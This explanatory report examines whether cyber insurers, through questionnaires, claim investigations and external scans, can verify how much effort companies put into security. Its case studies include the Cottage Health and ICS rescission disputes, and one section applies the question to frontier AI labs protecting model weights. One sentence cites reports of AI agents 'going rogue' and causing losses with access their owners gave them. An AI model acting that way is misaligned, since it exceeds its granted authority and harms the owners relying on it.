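# Cyber insurance underwriting as a way to verify security effort

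## What cyber insurance covers and why insurers examine security

Cyber insurance covers part of an organisation's losses when intruders get into its computer systems or those systems fail, in return for a yearly premium. Technology companies and insurers began selling it together in 1998, at first as something close to a product warranty. One of the earliest policies listed in Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan's *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) paid at most $20,000 per incident.

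Before agreeing to insure a company, an insurer examines its security to estimate how likely it is to claim. The insurer then decides whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers call this decision underwriting. Customers, regulators and investors mostly cannot inspect a company's security themselves, but an insurer can ask for evidence and loses money if it judges badly. Insurers might therefore also serve as private verifiers of how much effort companies put into security.

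### What a policy pays for

Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) shows what a small policy covers. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insure the English local council for up to £250,000 over one year. They pay for claims that others bring against the council, and for business interruption, which is income lost while systems are down, once an outage has lasted eight hours. They also pay for forensic investigators, incident responders, lawyers, data recovery and the costs of extortion. The council pays the first £1,000 of a third-party claim or an interruption loss, an amount called the retention. No retention applies to the responders and investigators, presumably because the insurer wants the council to call them at once without worrying about the bill.

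Larger insurers sell much the same coverage. A sample Chubb policy for small businesses has separate agreements for incident response, business interruption, data recovery and extortion. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026) adds reputational loss, outages at a supplier the policyholder depends on, and several kinds of payment fraud. Insurers call the policyholder's own losses first-party and its liability to others third-party. Third-party costs include lawsuits and regulators' investigations.

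Sources differ on which costs make up most of a cyber claim. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that business interruption is commonly the largest component. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a study for an association of insurance companies, cites claims figures in which lawyers, forensic firms and other crisis specialists account for about 52% of expenses on average. The mix probably varies with the size of the victim, since an hour of downtime costs a factory far more than it costs a parish council.

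Policies also exclude many losses. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues read filings that insurers made with US state regulators between 2007 and 2017. They found common exclusions for acts of war, for disregard of computer security, and for theft of intellectual property unless a breach caused it. Under data recovery, Beazley's *Policy wording* does not cover the value of lost data that isn't restored or the cost of upgrading a system. Most policies also require a definite security event, such as unauthorised access, before they pay. Reuters reports that insurers are reviewing that condition because an AI agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner gave it.

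### Who takes part, and how large the market is

A company that wants cover usually goes to a broker, who collects information about it and seeks quotes from several insurers. An underwriter at each insurer decides whether to offer one. In *The Barriers to Sustainable Risk Transfer in the Cyber-Insurance Market*, Skeoch and Ioannidis (2023) describe the underwriter's work as a subjective judgement about how likely a loss is and whether any price would both attract the client and leave a profit. Actuaries help with the mathematics, but the broker's relationship with the underwriter also matters. If a large company needs more cover than any one insurer will sell, the broker assembles a tower, which is a stack of policies from different insurers.

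Reinsurers insure the insurers. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of every loss in a portfolio, or it may pay only above a threshold. For example, "$15mn xs $10mn" means that it pays up to $15 million of losses beyond the first $10 million. Estimates collected by Skeoch and Ioannidis suggest that insurers passed on about 35% to 50% of cyber premiums to reinsurers around 2021. But reinsurers rely on the insurer's description of its portfolio, which is based on what applicants told their brokers, and few reinsurers have specialist cyber underwriters. A large part of the financial risk is therefore held by companies two steps removed from anyone who has inspected the applicants' security.

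Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (September 2026) projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, about two thirds of it from North America. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* estimates nearly $15 billion for 2025, while Pain and Romanosky give about $16 billion. Swiss Re and Munich Re both sell cyber reinsurance, so these are commercial estimates, though they roughly agree. By Swiss Re's estimate, 60–70% of large companies have cover, compared with 5–10% of the smallest firms, and large US companies buy limits of about $120 million on average. Prices have fallen for four years running because supply exceeds demand, which affects how selective underwriters can be.

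### Effort, risk and insured loss

A company that has never made a claim is not necessarily secure, because security effort, breach risk and insured loss are different things. Security effort is what an organisation spends and does to prevent, detect and contain intrusions, whether or not an attack follows. Breach risk is the probability and size of harm from intrusions over a given period. Insured loss is the part of a breach's harm that the policy pays for.

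A claims record can be a poor guide to an organization's security. A wholesaler might leave old software unpatched and keep no backups, yet file no claims for three years because nobody happens to attack it. A hospital might patch promptly, train its staff and test its backups, yet file a large claim because criminals enter through a flaw in a supplier's product before any fix exists. On claims alone, the wholesaler looks like the better risk. Claims records also miss some losses. If an intruder copies an engineering firm's drawings for its next product, but nothing stops working, no customer data leaks and nobody sues, the insurer pays nothing, even though the firm may lose its market to a competitor two years later.

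The way a policy calculates payment helps explain the third case. Let C be the part of the harm that the policy covers, R the retention and L the limit. The insurer pays C − R, but never less than zero or more than L. On the parish council's terms, an interruption loss of £40,000 costs the insurer £39,000, and a loss of £900 costs it nothing. For the engineering firm, C is close to zero however great the harm.

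Whether information theft costs the insurer anything depends on the policy's wording and on whether the victim notices the theft. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders reached a great many organisations through one supplier's software, apparently to spy on them. Skeoch and Ioannidis expected few significant claims beyond the cost of investigation. But the American Academy of Actuaries (2023), citing US insurance regulators, lists theft of customer lists or trade secrets among the risks that a policy may cover. Majuca and colleagues also quote a 2002 Lloyd's policy wording that covered malicious copying of trade secrets if the firm had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

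### Why an insurer looks at security at all

Two long-standing problems give insurers a reason to examine applicants' security. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier applicants to seek more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose every firm in a market would lose £1 million in a breach. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, a fair premium would be £10,000 for the careful firms and £50,000 for the careless ones. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge everyone £30,000 to break even. The careful firms then pay three times their expected loss, and some will go without cover. As they leave, the average risk of the remaining firms rises, and so does the premium. In the worst case, only the careless firms remain, each paying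 £50,000.

Economists have long known that an insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones without inspecting them, by offering a choice between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Careless firms choose full cover because they expect to need it, while careful firms choose the cheaper policy. This leaves careful firms partly uninsured only because they cannot prove that they are careful. An inspection that could prove it would let them buy full cover at a fair price.

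Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Pain and Romanosky report a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used US data from one of the largest insurance brokers for 2019 to 2022. Firms with past incidents, or with worse scores from outside security-rating vendors, were more likely to buy cover. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same pattern could arise if insurers chose to accept risky firms at higher premiums.

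When an insurer bears part of a firm's losses, the firm has less incentive to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard. For example, a security measure that costs £20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a £1 million loss by three percentage points saves £30,000 a year in expected losses, so an uninsured firm should buy it. If an insurer bears 90% of the loss, the firm itself saves only £3,000, which is less than the measure costs. The insurer can restore the full £30,000 benefit by taking £27,000 off the premium, but only if it can observe whether the firm has adopted the measure.

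When an insurer cannot observe a policyholder's security, it can use less precise tools, such as the retention and the limit, which leave some of the loss with the policyholder. Majuca and colleagues also found clauses that made payment depend on the firm keeping its security at least as good as when the policy began, and others that denied cover to firms that failed to back up their files. They note that an insurer needs to examine security at the start to sort applicants, and may not have to repeat this often, but it has to keep checking to guard against moral hazard, because a policyholder can relax its security soon after signing.

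It is unclear how much insured firms reduce their security effort in practice. Ning found no sign that taking out insurance raised a firm's risk, measured either by security scores or by incidents. In the model from *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, however, insured firms do less to prevent a breach in most cases, but more to limit the damage afterwards. Containing an intrusion is also part of security effort, so insurance could lower one component of effort and raise another, and a verifier would have to say which it had measured.

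### The expectation of 2006

Majuca and colleagues thought that insurers had largely solved the problem of sorting applicants by risk. In their account, an applicant filled in a questionnaire of up to about 250 questions and attached its written security policy, the results of intrusion tests and the CVs of senior officers. The insurer then reviewed the premises and hiring procedures and scanned the network for weaknesses. Majuca and colleagues wrote that this assessment "allowed insurers to distinguish between high and low risk applicants". They expected careful firms to gain most, because those firms could at last show that they were careful. They also expected every firm to have a reason to improve, because premiums depended on the assessment.

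The logic is sound if the assessment measures what matters. The paper's evidence for this consists of policy wordings, application forms and trade-press accounts from the market's first years. It does not compare the later breaches of firms that insurers had rated safe with those of firms they had rated risky, and it concedes that insurers had little actuarial data. Its optimism also rested on the full inspection, which cost $20,000 to $25,000 in the examples given. The market was already turning to cheaper assessments, and some insurers had replaced the inspection with an online questionnaire or kept the physical visit for a last stage.

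Later evidence is less encouraging. In one filing that Romanosky and colleagues read, an insurer told its regulator that it had developed its rates by analysing those of its main competitors. Theorists still model effort as hidden. Hu, Ren and Zhang (2026), for example, work out the best contracts for a market with a single insurer and assume that policyholders choose "unobservable security effort". Pain and Romanosky favour a larger role for insurers but conclude that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they see little of a client's internal systems.

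### Frontier labs and the five premises

The hardest case for the method is a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most capable AI models. Such a company has to guard, among other things, its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The most worrying attackers are state-level ones, meaning intelligence services, military units, or groups with comparable skill, money and patience. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place and working, so their theft, much like the theft of the engineering firm's drawings, could cause enormous harm but might not lead to an insurance claim.

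The case for treating insurers as verifiers, when spelled out, needs five premises:

1. Insurers see security effort. Their evidence depends on what a company actually does, and a company cannot easily fake it.
2. What insurers see tracks breach risk, so that firms which look better to an underwriter suffer fewer or less harmful breaches.
3. Insurers act on what they see, by refusing cover, changing its price or attaching conditions.
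4. Outsiders can learn from those actions something about the company's security that they did not already know.
5. Premises 1 to 4 hold when the company is a frontier lab and the attacker is state-level.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold. An underwriter might see a client's weaknesses clearly but still match a rival's price, or might price them accurately but keep the file confidential. The fifth premise needs separate evidence because nearly everything insurers have learned about breaches comes from attacks that someone noticed and claimed for, and an intelligence service that steals a copy of the model weights has strong reason to keep the theft from being noticed.

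## What application questionnaires ask and how false answers are punished

For most applicants, the insurer's main evidence about security is the application questionnaire, in which the company describes itself. Writing an untrue answer takes no effort. The first premise, that insurers see effort a company cannot easily fake, therefore depends on how specific the questions are and what a company stands to lose by answering falsely.

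### From the form to the quote

*The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) draws on interviews with staff at nine insurers active in the UK about how they handle applications. The process starts when a broker makes an enquiry or a company sends in a completed form, often with the broker's help. The underwriter looks for gaps and contradictions in the answers and may then telephone the applicant's IT staff. Before making an offer, the underwriter usually also considers how the new policy would fit with the insurer's existing policies, because one failure at a shared supplier could produce many claims at once.

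Eight of the nine insurers regularly used a questionnaire, and seven regularly phoned the applicant's IT team. Four used intelligence from outside sources, three used automated tools, and two interviewed the board. Only one regularly audited applicants on site, and insurers described such audits as expensive and intrusive. The inspections that Majuca and colleagues praised in 2006 had become rare, at least in this small sample.

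How closely an insurer looks depends mostly on the applicant's size. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) held a 90-minute focus group with 12 UK-based insurance professionals, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. AXIS, an insurer, sponsored the research. The participants said there are too many small applicants to examine each one in detail, so the form may be all the underwriter sees. They expect a large company to provide reports, a detailed presentation and a meeting with its chief information security officer.

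A company that needs a tower of policies usually presents to all the insurers on a single call, where underwriters can pick up good questions from their competitors. According to Woods, each underwriter may receive only the lead insurer's form, or no form at all. The information they collect therefore varies from one large client to the next, which makes it harder to compare clients or to check later which answers mattered.

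Five of Woods's nine interviewees said that these calls give them a sense of the applicant's "security culture", but one of the five also said that calls are often a waste of time because the people on the line don't have the answers. That underwriter asks for the security chief's CV, reasoning that anyone insuring a single plane would want to see the pilot's. One of Nurse's participants thought that such impressions matter at least as much as anything an insurer can quantify. The impressions may well be informative, since an executive who has never tested the company's backups will probably struggle to describe a test. But a company can rehearse for a call, and neither study tested whether underwriters' impressions predict breaches.

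### What insurers ask about

Many of the questions help insurers estimate how much a breach would cost and have nothing to do with security effort. They ask for the company's revenue, number of employees, industry and the number of personal records it holds. Several of Woods's underwriters put the number of records among the most important facts on the form. A participant in Nurse's focus group believed that industry, turnover and the numbers of staff and customers go 80% of the way to setting a price.

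The security questions are mostly short. In the examples Woods collected, insurers ask whether the applicant backs up all critical data at least weekly, whether it restricts staff's ability to install software, and what its policy is on security patches (software makers' fixes for flaws in their products). Some insurers also ask for a separate signed statement about a control they consider essential.

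Of 24 application forms that British and American insurers and brokers produced between 2008 and 2016, 23 had questions about protection from malicious software, 22 about legal compliance, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. Only eight covered how the company would respond to an incident, and only eight covered security training for staff. None covered whether the company keeps an inventory of its devices or software, although these inventories are the first two items on the CIS Critical Security Controls, a ranked list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security. Inventories matter because a company is unlikely to patch a server it has lost track of. Only one form mentioned administrative privileges, which let an account change other accounts and systems, and only in connection with social media.

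The pattern makes sense if insurers choose questions based on the losses they cover. Backups shorten outages, and encryption makes a stolen laptop less likely to expose customers' data, so both reduce claims within the policy year. An insurer has less reason to ask about measures that take years to bring benefits, or that mainly protect trade secrets the policy does not cover. A form can therefore meet the insurer's needs and still be a poor measure of a company's overall security effort.

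More recent forms probably cover more topics. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, a broker's advice to its clients, says applications have become longer and more complex. They now cover matters such as email filtering, replacing unsupported software and restricting administrative privileges.

The number of questions on a subject is a poor guide to how important underwriters think it is. Woods asked insurers to rate the importance of each part of ISO/IEC 27002 and compared their ratings with the forms. The forms had relatively few questions on technical areas such as access control and encryption, which underwriters rated highly, and many on high-level policies and job responsibilities, which they rated lower. Woods suggests that underwriters may cover technical matters by telephone or may need fewer questions to settle them. He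 also notes that Romanosky and colleagues found in their study of American filings that most insurers collected security information without using it to set prices, but some of Woods's own interviewees said they used it to decide whether to offer cover.

### What a "yes" can hide

Some questions produce misleading answers even from honest applicants. Nurse and colleagues give the example of a form that asks whether the company performs quarterly penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A company that tests every month may feel obliged to tick "no" and then look worse than one that tests four times a year.

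Companies with very different security can truthfully answer yes to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" Multi-factor authentication requires a user to log in with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone app, so that a stolen password is not enough. One company might require it for every login. Another might require it for email but not for remote connections to its network. A third might require it for ordinary staff but not for the administrators who control its servers, so an intruder with an administrator's password could still log in.

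A company that requires the code everywhere in principle may still make exceptions. An old program may have no way to ask for one, a contractor may be waiting for a device, and accounts that run automated jobs have nobody to type it in. Even a few exceptions can add a lot of risk. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a set of slides for American insurance regulators, cites research in which multi-factor authentication cut takeovers by 98.56% among accounts whose passwords had leaked. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and criminals have a 2% chance each year of obtaining and trying the password to any one of them. If the second factor stops 98.56% of these attempts on every account, the chance that criminals take over at least one account in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.0144)^1000, or about 25%. If the company exempts 20 of the accounts, the chance rises to about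 50%, but the company would still answer yes when asked whether it requires the code. The calculation treats the accounts as independent, which real ones are not.

How a company sets up multi-factor authentication also matters. An older login method left switched on may accept a password alone, and codes sent by text message protect less well than codes from an app. Seymour and Woods cite one study in which text messages were 41% less effective for accounts with leaked passwords, and another in which they stopped only 76% of targeted attacks on Gmail accounts. They add that such details are hard for outsiders to measure. This may partly explain why, in a study by the broker Marsh that compared questionnaire answers with claims, multi-factor authentication was associated with a smaller drop in claims than ten other controls were.

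The same difficulty affects measures that depend on people. A participant in Nurse's focus group described a company that can tick the box for security training while its staff fall for more and more of the fake phishing emails sent to test them. Participants wanted to know whether measures work, and one suggested that penetration test reports would help because an outside firm writes them. Insurers might not fully trust even these reports, since the applicant chooses and pays the tester. Security chiefs also have little reason to volunteer evidence that a measure isn't working, because it may reflect badly on them.

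### Why insurers do not simply ask more

An underwriter could replace the question about multi-factor authentication with a request for a list of every account that can log in with a password alone. But the applicant's staff would have to compile the list, and a competing insurer may not ask for it. A claims specialist in Nurse's focus group said that "if you ask too many questions, it's too onerous", but that asking too few "comes back to bite you". Seymour and Woods also told regulators that too many questions hurt sales and that self-reported answers are unreliable. They were presenting for Coalition, an insurer that sells continuous monitoring with its policies and so benefits if people distrust questionnaires, but the focus group had reached much the same view four years earlier.

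A demanding form could improve an insurer's business if it drove only careless companies to rivals. But careful companies also value their time, and they will leave if a rival offers the same cover at the same price with a form that takes ten minutes. Brokers add to the pressure to keep forms short. One of Woods's interviewees said that brokers take "the path of least resistance", and another said that when there is too much insurance for sale, underwriters stop asking questions because they are "desperate to get the revenue in". Prices are still falling, so this pressure is probably strong now.

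Insurers ask even less once the policy has begun. The participants in Nurse's study said that they collect little or nothing between signing and renewal, usually 12 months later. A client normally has to report an acquisition only if it exceeds a threshold, for example 15% of revenue. One underwriter said that a university could buy a tiny payment processor, which would change its risk dramatically, and the insurer might never hear of it. At renewal, a broker may pass on little more than a statement that the business has not changed and has made no claims. Another underwriter argued that a company that has improved nothing in a year should pay more, because attackers have improved, but conceded that an insurer that raised the premium by 5% or 10% would lose the client to a competitor. An accurate form therefore shows only what a company was doing on the day it signed, which is a serious weakness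 if the aim is to verify effort.

### When an insurer finds a false answer

An insurer that discovers a false answer can refuse a claim or rescind the policy, which cancels it as though it had never existed. Lockton says American law generally allows rescission when the false statement was material, meaning it affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk. The company need not have intended to deceive, and the false statement need not be related to the loss. A company that was wrong about its backups could in principle lose its cover for a breach that backups would not have prevented.

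The dispute between the insurer Columbia Casualty and Cottage Health, a group of hospitals in California, shows how much a policyholder's answers can differ from its practice, if the insurer's account is right. In late 2013, the medical records of about 32,500 patients were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued, and Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the case but reserved the right to seek repayment, which it then went to court to get. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) sets out Cottage's answers on a "Risk Control Self Assessment" and what the insurer's investigation allegedly found.

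| What Cottage answered | What Columbia Casualty alleged |
|---|---|
| It checks for patches at least weekly and installs them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| It replaces factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the installation of the server's operating system |
| It can detect unauthorised access to sensitive information | It had no vulnerability scanner |
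| It reassesses threats at least yearly | It did not assess risks regularly, and it reviewed its security policies once every three years |

These are one side's allegations, and some are stronger than others. If there were no patches to install, Cottage could hardly have been installing them within 30 days. But a vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses rather than intruders, so the lack of one does not prove that Cottage was unable to detect unauthorised access.

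Columbia sought to recover everything it had spent, more than $5.1 million including legal and response costs. Besides rescission, it relied on a clause that excluded any loss arising from a failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Such a clause also punishes companies that answer truthfully when they apply but later let their controls lapse, which partly makes up for the lack of checks during the year. The policy made exceptions for employees who bypassed a control carelessly or without permission, but Columbia argued that these did not apply because Cottage had never had the controls.

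The courts were slow to consider whether the answers were false. A judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first (Winston & Strawn, *Court Enforces ADR Provision in Dismissing Columbia Casualty's Declaratory Relief Suit*, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. The federal court then paused that suit in favour of a parallel case in a state court (Sistrunk, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*, 2017). Columbia was still contesting the pause in September 2017, nearly four years after the breach (Mealey's, *Insurer Court Erred in Abdicating Its Duty to Exercise and Retain Jurisdiction*, 2017).

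Travelers moved much faster against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, when criminals got in with an administrator's username and password. When ICS applied for insurance, it told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). In March 2022 its president signed a statement about multi-factor authentication. The policy, for $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), began on 4 April. In May criminals attacked ICS again. Travelers refused the claim and in July asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

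H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a security newsletter for health organisations, summarises the court filing. Travelers said ICS had affirmed that it used multi-factor authentication for remote access to email and for both remote and internal access to administrative accounts. After the attack, Travelers said, it found that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on the firewall, which filters traffic into the network. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that on 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with each side paying its own costs.

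ICS gave in, so no court had to decide what the application's question meant. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, quotes it: "Indicate whether the Applicant requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access?" ICS answered yes. Travelers took the question to cover servers, but a company that required a code only from its firewall administrators could honestly answer yes. Taft thought Travelers might have had difficulty persuading a court of its reading. The separate signed statement was apparently more specific and would have been harder for ICS to explain away. Vague wording lets a company with weak security answer yes, and can also protect it later if the insurer tries to show that the answer was false.

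### Checking after a loss instead of before it

Insurers have a good economic reason to leave most of their checking until a client makes a claim. Only a small share of policyholders claim in any year, so an insurer that investigates only those can afford to be thorough. Insurers can also learn far more after an incident. Nurse's participants said they could then compare the application form with what the company actually did, and that the specialists who clean up a breach give them a detailed picture of how the business runs. If the threat of losing cover kept every applicant honest, insurers would hardly need to check anyone beforehand.

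The threat of losing cover deters false answers only if insurers are likely enough to uncover them. Suppose a company can save £20,000 a year by claiming to have a control it lacks, and each year it has a 3% chance of a loss for which the policy would pay £1 million. If the insurer always uncovers the lie after a claim, lying costs the company an average of £30,000 a year in lost cover, which is more than it saves. If the insurer uncovers the lie only half the time, the expected cost falls to £15,000 and lying becomes profitable. Nobody has published the real odds of detection. Lockton reports that insurers increasingly object to wrong answers but gives no figures. Insurance Journal said the ICS suit was thought to be among the first of its kind over multi-factor authentication.

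Rescission is also a milder penalty than it looks, because the insurer normally returns the premium when it takes away the cover, as Columbia offered to do in its complaint. This makes it a weak deterrent for companies that no insurer would accept if they told the truth, which are the ones an underwriter most needs to identify. If such a company lies and the insurer finds out, the company ends up uninsured with its premium back, roughly where an honest application would have left it, apart from the legal costs. If the insurer doesn't find out, it pays the company's claims.

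Deterrence also depends on the signer knowing the truth. The president of a manufacturing firm may mistakenly believe that its IT staff have switched on multi-factor authentication everywhere. The prospect of rescission should make him check with them, and the law firm Winston & Strawn concluded from the Cottage case that companies should vet their answers carefully. Such vetting probably makes answers more accurate, but it may also make them more guarded, because the safest answer legally is often the narrowest true one.

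A more basic drawback of checks after a loss is that they come too late to tell an outsider whether a company is secure now. Nobody challenged ICS's statement until criminals attacked, and if they had chosen another target, it might have gone unchallenged all year. During that time, a customer who took the policy as a sign of good security would have been wrong. A theft that nobody notices leads to no claim, and so to no investigation. The threat of rescission gives applicants a reason to answer carefully, so it can support a check made beforehand, but it can't replace one.

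Some of the alleged failings would have been easy to find in advance. Cottage's records were reachable through Google, and if Columbia is right that the server had allowed anonymous access since its installation, someone testing it from outside before the policy began could have discovered this in minutes. At ICS, an underwriter would probably have needed to look inside the network to learn that the servers required only a password.

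## What external scans can and cannot see

An insurer can use an external scan to check some of an applicant's answers without the applicant's help. The scan automatically examines the organisation's internet-facing systems, with no access to its internal network. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, points out that scans give a glimpse of how a company's controls work in practice rather than how the company designed them.

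According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers rely on scans much more than they did a decade ago. A scan takes minutes, which lets insurers cover more small and medium-sized firms. Underwriters still manually assess large companies with complex risks.

### Working out which systems belong to a company

A scan starts from little more than a company's name and website, so the scanner first needs a list of the systems that belong to the company. This list is hard to draw up because no global directory records who uses which IP address, the number that other computers use to reach a system on the public internet. According to *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025), existing registries often trace a block of addresses only as far as an internet provider, so most small organisations don't appear at all. Larger ones do appear, but they aren't required to keep their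 entries current, and mergers and sales soon make entries wrong.

The list of addresses a scan attributes to a company can include computers the company doesn't own and omit some that it does. If a manufacturer sells a division in March and the registry still lists the division's addresses under the manufacturer's name in December, any infection on the division's computers in between counts against the manufacturer. The list may also miss a server that an employee set up under another name and then forgot, although forgotten servers are among the least likely to receive patches.

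Matching an internet address to a company is hardest when the company rents its computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The provider holds the address and may soon give it to another customer, and several customers may share one. A scanner that assigns such an address to one company can attribute another customer's infection to that company. The ratings firm Black Kite leaves shared addresses out of its infection figures, according to *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026). This avoids those errors but leaves less to examine, and a small company that runs everything in the cloud may have no addresses of its own to scan.

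Sarabi and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the website. Their program visits the home page and some other pages, and records the technologies it recognises. It found 55 on the site of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, including content-management software, advertising trackers and a customer-support chatbot. The method worked for more than 95% of the sites they tried. They then used the results in a statistical model to estimate each organisation's chance of a breach.

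However, these signals are only loosely connected to security effort. A company's choice of chatbot may hint at how competent its technical staff are, but it doesn't protect anything. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) even includes customer reviews and opening hours among more than 500 features of each firm. Such features might help an insurer predict incidents, which would support the second premise, but they aren't evidence for the first.

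### What the scanner reads

Once it has a list of addresses, the scanner sends connection requests to each one and records the responses. It looks for open ports, which are numbered channels for different kinds of traffic. If the port for remote-desktop software is open, for example, anyone on the internet can try to log in. Many programs reply with their name and version, which the scanner compares with public lists of known vulnerabilities. The scanner also checks whether the certificates that prove a website's identity are valid, and whether the company has published the email settings that help other mail servers reject messages forged in its name.

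Rating firms also look for evidence outside the company's systems. They search collections of stolen passwords for the company's logins and compare its addresses with lists of machines that have sent spam or joined a botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, call such methods non-intrusive because the company doesn't have to take part.

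Matching version numbers can produce many false alarms. A software maker can fix a flaw without changing the version number, so a patched system may look unpatched. Black Kite scanned 18,160 suppliers of AI products and flagged a critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, but it didn't test whether an attacker could exploit what it found.

Black Kite checked one flaw more closely: Rapid Reset, which lets attackers knock a service offline. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to have it. A direct test confirmed the problem at 963 and found the vulnerable feature switched off at 1,059. Black Kite could not check the other 880 because they were behind content delivery networks, outside services that relay a website's traffic. So fewer than half of the companies it could check were vulnerable. Other flaws may produce fewer false alarms, but Hinton found no sign of a similar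 test for them.

Stolen passwords are also difficult to interpret because companies with more employees have more passwords to lose. Black Kite found recently stolen employee logins at 1.7% of suppliers with ten or fewer staff and at 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000, but the larger companies were not necessarily more careless. If every employee had the same 0.3% chance of losing a password to malicious software, a firm of five would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one theft, and a firm of 300 about a 59% chance. Black Kite has not analysed its figures per employee.

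### From findings to a rating, and whether ratings agree

A security rating is a score that a commercial firm computes mainly from external scans. The firm sorts its findings into categories, scores each category, and combines the scores using weights it chooses. It usually keeps the exact formula secret. Bitsight, one of the oldest rating firms, uses a scale from 250 to 900. RiskRecon scores companies out of 10, and SecurityScorecard gives letter grades from A to F.

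The weights a rating firm uses can matter as much as the scan's findings. Suppose a company scores 90 out of 100 for its email settings and 40 for its web applications. A firm that weights the two equally gives it 65. A firm that puts 80% of the weight on web applications gives it 50 from the same scan.

Keskin and colleagues tested whether rating firms agree with each other by asking ten of them to score the researchers' own employer, the University at Albany. Four agreed to provide a report.

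| Rating firm | Score | Share of the maximum | Firm's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 out of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of the education sector |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages are a poor basis for comparison because the scales don't all start at zero. Bitsight's lowest possible score is 250, so the university was only 45–49% of the way up that scale. The interpretations are more useful. FICO, Bitsight and RiskRecon all considered the university weak. ComplyScore was the exception, but it builds its assessments around a questionnaire and described this score as preliminary.

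The three firms that agreed overall still differed on important details. Bitsight reported that botnet infections were highly likely and that attackers had possibly exploited some devices, while RiskRecon gave the university a perfect 10 for showing no signs of compromise. An underwriter checking whether intruders were already inside would have received opposite answers from the two firms. However, the study covered only one university, and universities are unusual because thousands of students connect their own devices, so it can't show how often rating firms disagree about an ordinary business.

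CyberCompare, a firm that advises companies on buying security products, ran a similar comparison on a test website that it managed. It asked eight vendors to scan the site and published 21 example issues, 18 of which it confirmed as real. No issue appeared in all eight reports, and seven of the 18 appeared in only one. The vendors did not all scan the site at the same time, which may explain some of the differences, and many of the issues were minor. But the most widely reported issue, a missing email setting that anyone can look up, appeared in only six of the eight reports.

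Black Kite's research chief told Hinton that some insurers refuse to cover a company whose score falls below a threshold. Because rating firms can score the same company differently, a company near the threshold could pass with an insurer that buys one firm's ratings and fail with an insurer that buys another's. Under the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings*, a company can challenge a rating it thinks is wrong. Rating firms should also not publicise individual ratings under these principles, so a member of the public can't simply look one up.

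### From one scan to monitoring all year

A scan costs little to repeat, so an insurer can keep checking after the policy begins, when it learns almost nothing from questionnaires. Coalition does this for all its policyholders and sends them alerts, according to Seymour and Woods. The insurer keeps a record of the software each policyholder exposes to the internet. When someone discloses a serious vulnerability, it searches the record and warns the companies that run the affected version. Coalition claims in *After Mythos*, an article from April 2026, that it sends patching guidance the same day.

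Repeated scans can also show how quickly a company fixes problems, which is a better indication of effort than any single scan. Suppose two companies both run an outdated remote-access device on 1 March. One replaces it on 3 March and the other still has it in June. A single scan on 1 March would show the same problem at both. In *After Mythos*, Hoffman and Uddagiri argue that underwriters should look for applicants who repair problems quickly, since no company avoids serious vulnerabilities altogether. They work for Bitsight and Moody's, which sell this kind of data to insurers, but the argument is a good one, because a company can tidy its systems before a renewal scan but can't easily produce a year of prompt repairs without doing the work. The repair record also partly reflects the insurer's effort, since some companies patch only when the insurer alerts them.

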